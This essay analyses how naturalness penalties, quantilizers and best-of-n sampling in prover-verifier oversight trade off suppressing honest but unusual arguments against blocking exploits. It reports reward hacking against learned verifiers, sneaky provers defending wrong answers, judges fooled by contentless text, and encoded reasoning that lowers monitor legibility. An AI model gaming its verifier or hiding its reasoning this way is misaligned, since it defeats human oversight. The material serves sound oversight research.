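# How naturalness penalties on AI provers can suppress novel or superhuman honest arguments

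## Provers, verifiers and the demand that arguments look natural

A naturalness penalty discourages an AI system from making arguments that look unlike text people write. It comes up in scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. One system, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. The verifier, usually a weaker model and sometimes a person, judges whether the answer is correct. The penalty is meant to stop the prover from winning with strings that merely exploit the verifier's mistakes, but it may also penalize correct arguments if they are strange enough.

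In a hypothetical case, a prover has to show that a certain polynomial in three variables is never negative. A textbook proof would regroup the terms and cite a standard inequality. The prover instead writes the polynomial as a sum of eleven squares, with coefficients that run to dozens of digits. The proof is complete, because squares of real numbers are never negative and anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm that these add up to the original polynomial. But before the proof reaches the verifier, a fluency check scores how predictable its text is, and marks it down because long runs of unfamiliar digits are very hard to predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which is about protecting Google's Gemini models from instructions planted in emails, lists code and mathematics among the content that this kind of filter may wrongly flag.

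### A game with an untrusted player

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving accurate training supervision to increasingly powerful models. This is hard because the supervisor must decide whether to reward answers to problems it could not have solved. Complexity theorists have studied a version of this problem, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a trustworthy verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. Under reasonable assumptions, the verifier can solve many more problems this way than it could alone.

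*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to neural networks. In the game, the verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. One task was to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

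Later work splits the prover's job into two roles. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study on school mathematics, rewards a helpful prover for convincing solutions that are correct and a sneaky prover for convincing solutions that are incorrect. The verifier trains on both. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the two roles, with a faithful and a sneaky writer of proofs, and gives the sneaky one the right answer so that it can avoid giving it.

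Success requires completeness, meaning that the verifier accepts correct arguments, and soundness, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) defines both with error rates. The honest prover must get each true claim accepted with at least some stated probability, and the verifier must reject each false claim with at least some stated probability, whatever prover it faces. The two permitted error rates must add up to less than one, since otherwise a verifier that tossed a coin would qualify. The paper's running example is a weak model that cannot write a difficult program but has to decide whether a stronger model's code meets the specification.

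Completeness requires only one prover that can convince the verifier of true claims, while soundness requires that no prover can convince it of false ones. A naturalness penalty narrows the range of messages worth sending, which leaves fewer attacks that could break soundness but also fewer arguments for the honest prover to use.

The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies also matters. Anil and colleagues found that if the prover must fix its strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer. If the verifier commits to a checking rule first, before the problem appears, then in their idealized setting the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that this equivalence fails when the players have more freedom than that setting allows. When the verifier commits first, the prover can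 also search for messages that pass the fixed rule.

Protocols with learned verifiers rely on approximations. Kirchner and colleagues require only that the verifier withstand a limited set of attacks fairly close to what the honest prover would write. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to hard science questions before the smaller Haiku 4.5. The verifier accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. The acceptance rate rose to 9.1% when the prover also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defense. Both rates are low, but the test covered only two prompted strategies, and the prover was not trained against that verifier.

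### Why a learned verifier invites the rule

In a classical proof system, the verifier follows a known procedure, so a mathematician can prove what it will and will not accept. A learned verifier is a neural network trained on examples, and nobody can list all its errors because nobody can list all its possible inputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about reward models, the networks that score a model's responses in place of human raters. Reward models learn from a limited set of human-annotated examples, which cannot cover everything a model might write. To find the gaps, the researchers trained a model to produce responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. This model succeeded against leading reward models more than 80% of the time. Some of its successful responses had no punctuation, and others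 had random text in the middle.

Reinforcement learning tries outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so it finds such gaps even when nobody is looking for them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics against a weaker, fixed judge. The reward from the judge kept rising while the share of correct final answers fell.

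*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a similar drift. It reports the share of grading criteria a model has just learned to satisfy that a stronger panel of judges unanimously rejects. When training used a weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical tasks and from 63% to 75% on science tasks. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Better verifiers therefore reduce exploitation considerably but don't eliminate it.

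In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a learned verifier of this sort to reward a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. They found that as the model improved, its proofs tested the limits of the current verifier, so they kept retraining the verifier.

The reason for a rule about naturalness is that much of the text that optimization finds looks like nothing a person would write. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write continuations of fiction passages that a classifier would rate as positive. Without a penalty for drifting from the original language model, it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A network that learned to judge from sensible text is most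 reliable on sensible text, which is a tiny part of all possible strings. One of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues give for the penalty is that it keeps the model from moving too far from the range where the learned reward is valid.

The rule covers only part of the problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judge models accept answers with no content. Some of these were lone punctuation marks, but others were ordinary phrases that open a solution, with no solution after them. Fluency is also no sign of good intent. In one run that Ziegler and colleagues describe, a bug reversed the goal but kept the pull toward natural language, and the model wrote coherent text that was as offensive as it could make it.

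Researchers have protected a judge before by limiting what the other side can express. Kenton and colleagues got their best results by adding a critic that argued against each solution. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's output grew very long and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward longer text. Limits of up to 150 words fixed that. The team also says that the limits keep the critic from giving enough detail or nuance, even where a longer explanation might have helped the judge. A naturalness penalty involves a similar tradeoff, though it restricts a different feature of the text.

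### How to score naturalness

The usual measure of naturalness is a reference model, which is a language model trained largely on human text. It processes text as tokens, which are short units such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and these probabilities define what counts as natural.

A token to which the model assigns probability p has a surprise of ln(1/p) nats, so a token with probability 1 has a surprise of zero. The surprise of a text is the sum of the surprises of its tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among at each step.

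Suppose a phrase has four tokens and the reference model gave each a probability of one half. Each token contributes 0.69 nats, so the phrase totals 2.77 nats and has a perplexity of 2. If one token is instead a group of three digits that the model can only guess, with a probability of one in a thousand, that token contributes 6.91 nats. The total rises to 8.99 nats and the perplexity to about 9.5. If the sum-of-squares proof contains two hundred such groups, they alone contribute about 1,380 nats.

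*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) measured the perplexity of documents that an attacker had optimized to jam a question-answering system. These documents averaged 290.6, compared with 15.9 for the ordinary documents that the system retrieved.

With a gap that wide, the obvious measure is a perplexity cut-off, which rejects any text above a chosen threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested one against machine-optimized strings meant to make chatbots ignore their safety training. It caught practically all of them. It also flagged around one in ten ordinary user requests, a rate that they considered untenable for a filter used alone. (Those requests were everyday instructions, so the figure says little about how often a cut-off would reject an unusual proof.)

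Average perplexity can also hide a few improbable tokens in a long text. If the same three-digit group appears in a text of four hundred tokens instead of four, the perplexity is 2.03, barely above 2. The team therefore also scored text in windows of ten tokens. With the attack methods of 2023, it was hard to keep perplexity low and still have the attack work, but *Machine Against the RAG* points out that an attacker can build naturalness into the search from the start.

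The other common form is a KL penalty, which applies during training. It penalizes the prover in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the prover's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's. For each token the prover writes, the training program compares the probability the prover gave it with the probability the reference model would have given it. The reference model is usually the prover's own starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the typical setup when a model trains on a learned reward, and explains that a model optimizing only the reward may exploit its errors. Kirchner and colleagues used a small KL penalty, and their starting model had already had some extra training on mathematical text that included human-written proofs.

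A cut-off discards an unusual argument after the prover has produced it, whereas a KL penalty changes what the prover learns to produce, so the argument may never appear.

### The worry in four premises

An unusual honest argument is a correct argument, offered for a true answer, that the reference model finds improbable. The worry is that naturalness penalties suppress such arguments just where oversight will depend on them, and it rests on four premises:

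1. Correct arguments beyond human competence tend to be improbable under a model of human text.
2. The penalty keeps provers from finding such arguments, or from giving them.
3. Verification then comes to favor familiar reasoning.
4. The arguments lost in this way are ones that the oversight of stronger systems needs and could have used.

No known experiment measures the whole chain, and one premise can hold without the other. The eleven squares give the first premise only shallow support, because nearly all of their improbability is in the digits. The prover could describe the method in plain prose and hand the coefficients to a program. An argument built on a concept that nobody has named yet might be improbable in a way that is harder to move out of the text, or it might consist of quite ordinary sentences. The second premise depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for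 a convincing, correct answer.

Verifiers may favor familiar reasoning even without a naturalness penalty. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores on judging proofs but didn't make them more precise at picking out correct final answers. They conclude that current models often reward style or procedure over mathematical validity. If so, anyone who blames the penalty has to show how much it adds to the existing bias.

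The fourth premise holds only if oversight needs the lost arguments and could have used them. If no available verifier could have followed an argument, filtering it out does not weaken oversight. Losing the sum-of-squares proof therefore weakens oversight only if the verifier has some way to multiply out the squares.

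## How a likelihood penalty sets the price of an argument

Whether a KL penalty keeps a prover from giving an unusual honest argument depends on how large the penalty is relative to the reward for convincing the verifier. A designer can calculate exactly how much more reward the unusual argument must earn than a familiar one before a fully trained prover will prefer it.

### The objective and its optimum

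Let y be a complete text that the prover might write about a given problem, and let R(y) be the reward it earns from the verifier. The reference model would write y with probability π₀(y), and the prover writes it with probability π(y). Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the texts that the prover writes.

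The coefficient β converts nats into reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes it as setting how much reward is needed to justify a departure of a given size, and includes the penalty in the reward. The total reward for a text y is then R(y) minus β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the prover is than the reference model to write y.

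Finding the best possible prover takes only a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact version. Give each text the weight π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of all the weights. Dividing each weight by Z gives a probability distribution, π*. The reward and the penalty now combine into a single logarithm, and the objective becomes

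β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same whatever the prover does. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest when the prover's distribution is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by differentiating the objective under the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, where β corresponds to temperature, and remarks that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

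The best prover therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. If β is very large, these factors are all close to 1 and the prover writes like the reference model. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the texts with the highest reward. Between these extremes, every text that the reference model could have written keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for a generator trained against a verifier. A KL penalty can therefore make an honest argument extremely rare but not impossible.

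### When the honest argument wins

To compare an honest argument with a false one, divide one probability by the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(odds of honest to false) = (reward gap)/β − (extra surprise)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives a relation that holds for any two outputs. For an honest argument and a false one, it implies that the honest argument is more probable only if its reward advantage exceeds its extra penalty, which is β times its extra surprise. The extra surprise is how many more nats the honest argument carries than the false one under the reference model.

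Suppose a problem has a tempting wrong answer. The reference model almost always produces a familiar argument for it, so this false argument has a probability near 1 and a surprise near zero. All wordings of the honest argument together have probability e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so the extra surprise is 30 nats. The verifier gives the honest argument a reward of 1 and the false one a reward of 0.

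| β | Price of the honest argument | Logarithm of the odds | Odds of honest to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −20 | 1 to 485 million |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | −10 | 1 to 22,000 |
| 1/30 | 1 | 0 | even |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | +70 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ to 1 |

At β = 0.1, the fully trained prover argues for the wrong answer almost every time, even though the verifier makes no mistakes. This behavior is optimal under the training objective, so it isn't a training failure. The honest argument's share rises abruptly, from 1% to 99%, as β falls from about 0.039 to 0.029.

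GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule in a small simulation with two good outputs. The more familiar one had a reward of 0.75 and a surprise of 4.05 nats, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a surprise of 5.95 nats. The preference should switch at β ≈ 0.132, which is the reward gap of 0.25 divided by the extra surprise of 1.9 nats. The trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

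Suppose a weaker verifier scores the honest argument at 0.6 and the false one at 0.4. With a reward gap of 0.2, the odds are even at β = 0.2/30, or 1/150, so β has to be five times lower than before to get the same result. At β = 0.01, which overwhelmingly favored the honest argument with the stronger verifier, the odds are now 22,000 to 1 against it. If the verifier scores the false argument even slightly higher, no value of β makes the honest argument more likely than the false one, and lowering β increases the false argument's advantage.

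A lower β also lets in exploits. At β = 1/30, a text that earns a full point more from the verifier than ordinary text can carry up to 30 nats of extra surprise and still win. At β = 1/150, the limit is 150 nats. The optimized documents in *Machine Against the RAG* carried roughly 2.9 more nats per token than ordinary ones, so fifty tokens of such text would carry about 145 extra nats. If that text fooled the verifier completely, the penalty would keep it out at β = 1/30 but not at β = 1/150. A designer who lowers β to make up for a weak verifier therefore gives up protection where it is most likely to be needed.

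A small β can also reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is small enough, any advantage in correctness outweighs closeness to the reference model. A model that cannot match the ideal distribution exactly then tends to settle on a few correct outputs and lose the rest.

The penalty on a text depends on how surprising it is, not directly on whether it is true, so some exploits could incur very little penalty. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference model that is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted human behavior. In a novel situation, such a predictor cannot rule out simple behaviors, so it must assign them meaningful probability. They prove that after a simple but unprecedented event, some policy with near-maximal reward stays within a small KL divergence of the predictor, and that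 the bound does not depend on how long the policy runs. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty and found consistent behavior, though they consider present systems too weak to show the failure fully. Their theorem concerns agents that act over a lifetime. If something similar holds for arguments, a trick with a short description could incur a smaller penalty than an honest argument with a long one.

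### Two correct arguments with the same reward

The worked example has no familiar correct argument. Often there will be one, and a verifier that judges only correctness will give it the same reward as a rare correct argument. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the odds between the two then stay exactly where the reference model had them, at every value of β. Weakening the penalty improves a rare argument's odds against arguments with lower rewards, but never against an equally rewarded familiar one.

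They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. The formula predicts that the original ratio between the two should stay the same. However, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start.

This sort of loss may not matter much for the problem at hand, since the verifier still gets a correct argument it can use. The penalty does more harm when the unusual argument is the only correct one available, or is much more convincing than the others.

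GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the rewards. They pick a reward threshold and take the most familiar output above it as an anchor. Every other output above the threshold then gets the anchor's reward plus β times how much more surprising it is than the anchor. This exactly cancels the penalty for being less familiar, so all outputs above the threshold become equally probable.

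In the worked example with the excellent verifier, the refund changes nothing, because only the honest argument clears any sensible threshold and so it is its own anchor. With the weaker verifier and a threshold of 0.4, both arguments clear the threshold, and the odds between them become even for any β (treating each argument as one item). But the refund also applies to every exploit that scores above 0.4, however strange its text, so texts above the threshold are no longer penalized for being unnatural.

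All of these odds assume a fixed verifier. If the verifier is also learning, the optimum changes as it learns. In the imitation-learning method in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the learner recomputes the closed-form solution every round against a newly changed reward function. The formula also describes the result of perfect optimization, but a real prover has to come across the rare argument first.

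### Why all the wordings count

The e⁻³⁰ in the example is the probability of the honest argument summed over all its wordings. Any single wording is far less likely. If the argument runs to 600 tokens and ordinary prose on the subject carries about 1 nat per token, one exact wording has a surprise of around 630 nats, of which 600 come from the choice of words and 30 from the argument itself. Each wording of the false argument is also improbable, at about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, even though the reference model almost always gives that argument in some wording.

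The KL penalty leaves out the 600 nats due to wording if the prover varies its wording as the reference model would. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* splits the divergence into the average surprise of the prover's texts under the reference model, minus their average surprise under the prover's own distribution. For a prover that always makes the honest argument but varies the wording in this way, the first term is 630 nats and the second is 600, so the divergence is 30. If the prover always recites one fixed wording, the second term is zero and the divergence is the full 630.

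The correct upper limit on β is 1/30. Comparing one honest string with the whole family of false ones would wrongly give a limit of 1/630.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) ran into the same issue in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, which studies how reinforcement learning narrows the reasoning of language models. An exact text almost never recurs in training, so they group texts into strategies. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if a training step that reinforces one also reinforces the other, and if both respond alike to updates from other solutions. Although this definition doesn't refer to meaning, the groups lined up with distinct solution methods when they compared correct solutions to competition-style problems.

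Huang and colleagues then prove a version of the switching rule for strategies. Once the reward gap between the best strategy and the runner-up is large enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. They regard this concentration as a danger because their models lost accuracy after narrowing to fewer strategies. But under a KL penalty, a rare honest argument can win only through such concentration.

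Adding up the wordings is simple only if the verifier rewards them all equally. Suppose it accepts one wording in a thousand and gives the rest nothing. The prover then has to concentrate on that thousandth, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The penalty before multiplying by β rises from 30 to 36.9 nats, so β has to be below 0.027 instead of 0.033. The penalty is therefore larger for an argument that the verifier accepts in only one phrasing than for one it accepts in many.

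### Totals, averages and windows

Cohen and colleagues note that when a model writes one token at a time, its total KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A KL penalty therefore accumulates across tokens, while a perplexity cut-off averages over them, and the difference can be very large.

In the 600-token argument, an extra 30 nats comes to 0.05 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by e^0.05, a rise of about 5%. That is too small for any practical perplexity cut-off to detect. But under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, the same argument loses by 485 million to 1.

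With ten-token windows like those of Jain and colleagues, the location of the surprise in the text also matters. The table compares four invented arguments with ordinary text of the same length. In the third, a new term adds 12 nats of surprise when it first appears and 1 nat at each of 60 later uses, because a language model predicts a word more easily once the text has used it.

| Argument | Total extra surprise | Average perplexity, relative to ordinary text | Worst ten-token window, relative to ordinary text | Largest β at which it wins, for a reward gap of 1 |
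|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens, slightly unusual throughout | 30 nats | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 0.033 |
| 600 tokens, one surprising step of ten tokens | 30 nats | 1.05 times | 20 times | 0.033 |
| 600 tokens, new vocabulary | 72 nats | 1.13 times | 3.3 times | 0.014 |
| 6,000 tokens, slightly unusual throughout | 300 nats | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 0.0033 |

A summed penalty penalizes long arguments most. The last argument in the table is no more unusual per sentence than the first, but its penalty is ten times as large. An averaged penalty doesn't depend on length, and a single surprising step in an otherwise ordinary proof barely changes it. Recurring new vocabulary raises the average more, and extra length doesn't dilute the effect because the new term keeps appearing. If the third argument ran to 6,000 tokens with the term just as frequent, its perplexity would still be about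 11% above normal. Window scores most heavily penalize the one surprising step, which may well be the idea that makes the proof work.

Summing the penalty over tokens also favors small edits. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes models that train without known answers and earn reward when their final answer agrees with the majority of their own attempts. Under a summed penalty, changing the reasoning adds to the penalty at every step, while changing only the answer adds to it at a few tokens. The way to gain reward with the least penalty is therefore to leave the reasoning as it was and change the answer. A similar penalty gives a prover an incentive to keep its familiar prose and alter as few tokens as possible, even if the honest argument needs a different approach from the first line.

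Designers sometimes think of a naturalness penalty as subtracting β times the text's surprise from its reward. This rule is harsher than the KL penalty because it gives no credit for varied wording. An honest argument that needs 100 more tokens than its false rival would have about 100 more nats of surprise, even if all the extra tokens were ordinary. At β = 1/30, that would reduce its reward by more than 3 points, in a game where a prover can win at most 1.

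The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The usual version averages over what the prover writes, while the reversed version averages over what the reference model writes and so penalizes the prover for abandoning familiar texts. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for the reversed version. In the worked example, their formula gives the honest argument a probability of about 1 − β, which is 90% at β = 0.1, and would do so even for an argument far rarer than e⁻³⁰. An equally rare exploit with the same reward would benefit just as much. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some implementations of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may estimate the reversed version although their designers meant to use the usual one.

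### Quantilizers put a limit on the harm

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to hold back an optimizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions that a trusted source might take and picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than looking for the best available action.

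For the prover, the trusted source is the reference model. The prover ranks all the texts the reference model might write by the verifier's score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their combined probability reaches q, and samples from those in proportion to their probability under the reference model. With q = 0.1, the prover gives a typical argument from the highest-scoring tenth of what the reference model would have written. With q = 1, it just imitates the reference model.

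Quantilizers are appealing because they limit expected harm even when nobody knows how the verifier fails. A quantilizer samples from a part of the reference model's distribution with total probability q, which multiplies the probability of any text by at most 1/q. Expected harm is the sum of each text's harm times its probability, so it also grows by a factor of at most 1/q. If the reference model would write a damaging text that fools the verifier once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000.

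But the same limit applies to the honest argument. Even if the verifier ranks it above everything else, setting q = 0.01 raises its probability only a hundredfold, from e⁻³⁰ to about one in a hundred billion. To produce it half the time, the quantilizer needs q = 2e⁻³⁰, and the harm can then grow by a factor of five trillion. The guarantee against the one-in-a-million exploit is already empty at q = one in a million, which is only small enough to reach arguments with about 14 nats of surprise.

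A KL penalty sets a similar limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of any text by at most e^(1/β). At β = 1/30 that is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Any β low enough to make an improbable honest argument likely could do the same for an exploit that scores as high.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's results and works out when they apply. It splits what the designer wants into a part the score captures and a part it misses. If the score can overstate an action's value without limit but understate it only by a bounded amount, some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. If the reverse is true, the best guarantee comes from either picking the top-scoring action or plain imitation, and quantilizing does worse. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation has a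 guarantee.

Unusual honest arguments are valuable to oversight precisely when the verifier gives them too little credit, and the case for quantilizers assumes that this undervaluing is limited. That assumption is reasonable if overlooking an argument leads, at worst, to one wrong answer.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simple games with misleading scores. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning earned a high score but played badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation of the human players in one game, which involved making a one-legged robot hop forward. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

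A quantilizer's results also depend on the set of options it chooses from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupted state, where the observed reward is slightly higher but the true reward is zero. A soft-max rule, which gives each action a weight that rises exponentially with its apparent value, nearly always sends the agent to the corrupted state because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that picks among states goes to each state half the time.

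An exploit with countless wordings is like that corrupted state. The KL optimum is also a soft-max rule weighted by the reference model, so an exploit benefits from all its phrasings, just as an honest argument does. Everitt and colleagues' solution requires someone to group the options sensibly beforehand, and it works well only if good states far outnumber corrupted ones. Under their assumptions, with at most 0.1% of states corrupted, the agent loses no more than about 6% of the attainable reward.

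### Best-of-n sampling

Few people build quantilizers, but many use best-of-n sampling, which behaves much like one. The reference model writes n answers, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This procedure has no explicit naturalness penalty, but the sampling still limits the system to answers that the reference model happened to write.

The probability that a given text appears among n draws is at most n times its probability in a single draw. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any text, and the expected harm, by at most n, which is the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A thousand draws are enough to sample arguments with a surprise of about 7 nats, and a million draws are enough for about 14. The honest argument, at 30 nats, would need around seven trillion draws to have an even chance of appearing.

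Moderately rare exploits turn up much sooner. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a system with a learned safety check and two possible outputs, a common safe one and a rare unsafe one that passes the check and gets a higher score. The system draws n outputs and returns the unsafe one whenever it appears among them. If the unsafe output has a one-in-a-million probability, a thousand draws include it about 0.1% of the time, and five million draws include it more than 99% of the time.

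*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) examines prompts for which the model is very unlikely to produce any acceptable answer, where this problem is worst. On such a prompt, the chance of selecting a bad answer that the scorer rates as good rises with the number of samples, n, until n is large enough for good answers to start appearing. An argument with probability e⁻³⁰ would take trillions of samples to appear, so at any practical n, further sampling would mostly give the verifier more chances to be wrong.

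## Natural, legible and checkable are three different properties

KL penalties, quantilizers and best-of-n sampling all limit how improbable an argument can be. Designers accept that limit because they want arguments to be legible (people can follow them) and checkable (verifiers can judge them), but a probable argument may be neither.

An argument is natural if the reference model finds it probable. It is legible if a person can easily follow it. It is checkable if the verifier would judge it correctly even with a sneaky prover trying to fool it.

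Anyone with the reference model can measure naturalness from the text alone. Legibility also depends on the reader. Checkability depends on texts that nobody has written yet, because a verifier that accepts a correct argument might also accept an incorrect argument that imitates it. Kirchner and colleagues therefore define checkability for a prover and a verifier together. Their completeness condition also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. Their soundness condition covers only provers from the same model family, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size and training.

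### Arguments with one property and not the others

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same research, uses a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45.

Suppose the prover's whole argument is the line "11 11 × 101 × 101101 =". The numbers are in binary and each operation comes after the numbers it applies to, so the line means that 3 × 3 × 5 equals 45. The proof is correct but not natural, since people almost never write this way and the reference model assigns it a low probability. It is also not legible to most readers. It is still checkable, because a verifier that can match the first three numbers to the problem and run a short program on the rest will accept this line and reject any line with a wrong number in it.

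Another prover might use pancakes to represent years. Aliya is a plate of three pancakes, Shawna is three of those plates, and the dad is five Shawnas, or 45 pancakes. A child could follow this, but it is an improbable way to explain ages, and a small verifier trained only on textbook solutions may be unable to tell it from a version that wrongly ends with 40. If so, the argument is legible but neither natural nor checkable.

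One of Kirchner and colleagues' provers wrote a solution that was natural but neither legible nor checkable. The problem was to work out how many glasses of lemonade Alex had left after making 120 and selling 60% of them. The solution starts with the meaning of the word "lemonade", moves on to whether relatives had pressured Alex into selling it, and never works out the answer, which is 48 glasses. The sentences are ordinary English, but they contain no reasoning that a person could follow. The verifier still gave the solution a high score.

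A false proof can also be easy to follow. In one of OpenAI's examples, a sneaky prover multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The wording is familiar and the arithmetic is right. A naturalness penalty would barely affect this argument, because its only fault is that one number doesn't match the problem.

### Other meanings of legibility

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover legible to a verifier when the pair is approximately complete and sound, which is closer to what "checkable" means here. They measure legibility to people by how accurately someone judges solutions under a time limit.

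*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility by whether a person can follow a model's reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. Confused reasoning that explores dead ends can still get full marks. A separate score for coverage measures whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user doesn't know gets the lowest legibility score but can get full marks for coverage if a translation would reveal every step. The binary proof is a case of this kind.

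To test their scoring, the team damaged clear reasoning in different ways. Encoding the reasoning or rewriting it in a made-up language reduced the legibility score to 0–50% of the maximum, depending on how severe the change was. Deleting steps lowered the coverage score but often left the remaining text legible.

Emmons and colleagues then used a language model to score five reasoning models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions that those five had answered correctly. All five averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. So correct reasoning on hard questions was usually readable in 2025, at least by the language model's scores. However, these questions had known answers, and they didn't test models that were trying to evade a monitor.

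### Unusual wording, steps and conclusions

An argument may be improbable because of its wording, because it takes a step people rarely take, or because its conclusion is unexpected. The binary proof is unusual only in its wording, since it uses the standard method and gets the expected answer. A likelihood score adds all three kinds of surprise together.

To see this, suppose that each text uses one method to reach one conclusion. The rules of probability then split the reference model's probability for the text into three factors:

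π₀(text) = π₀(conclusion) × π₀(method, given the conclusion) × π₀(wording, given both)

Here π₀(conclusion) is the total probability of all the texts that reach that conclusion, however they argue for it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

surprise of the text = surprise of the conclusion + surprise of the method + surprise of the wording

The table compares four invented arguments with a familiar argument for the expected answer. All figures are extra nats.

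| Argument | Conclusion | Method | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard proof in an invented notation | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| New method in plain prose | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Standard method with an unexpected answer | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Slightly unusual in every way | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the prover's wording varies as the reference model's would, except for the extra surprise in the table, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 subtracts 1.2 points from the reward in all four cases. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell a needlessly cryptic proof from a new discovery.

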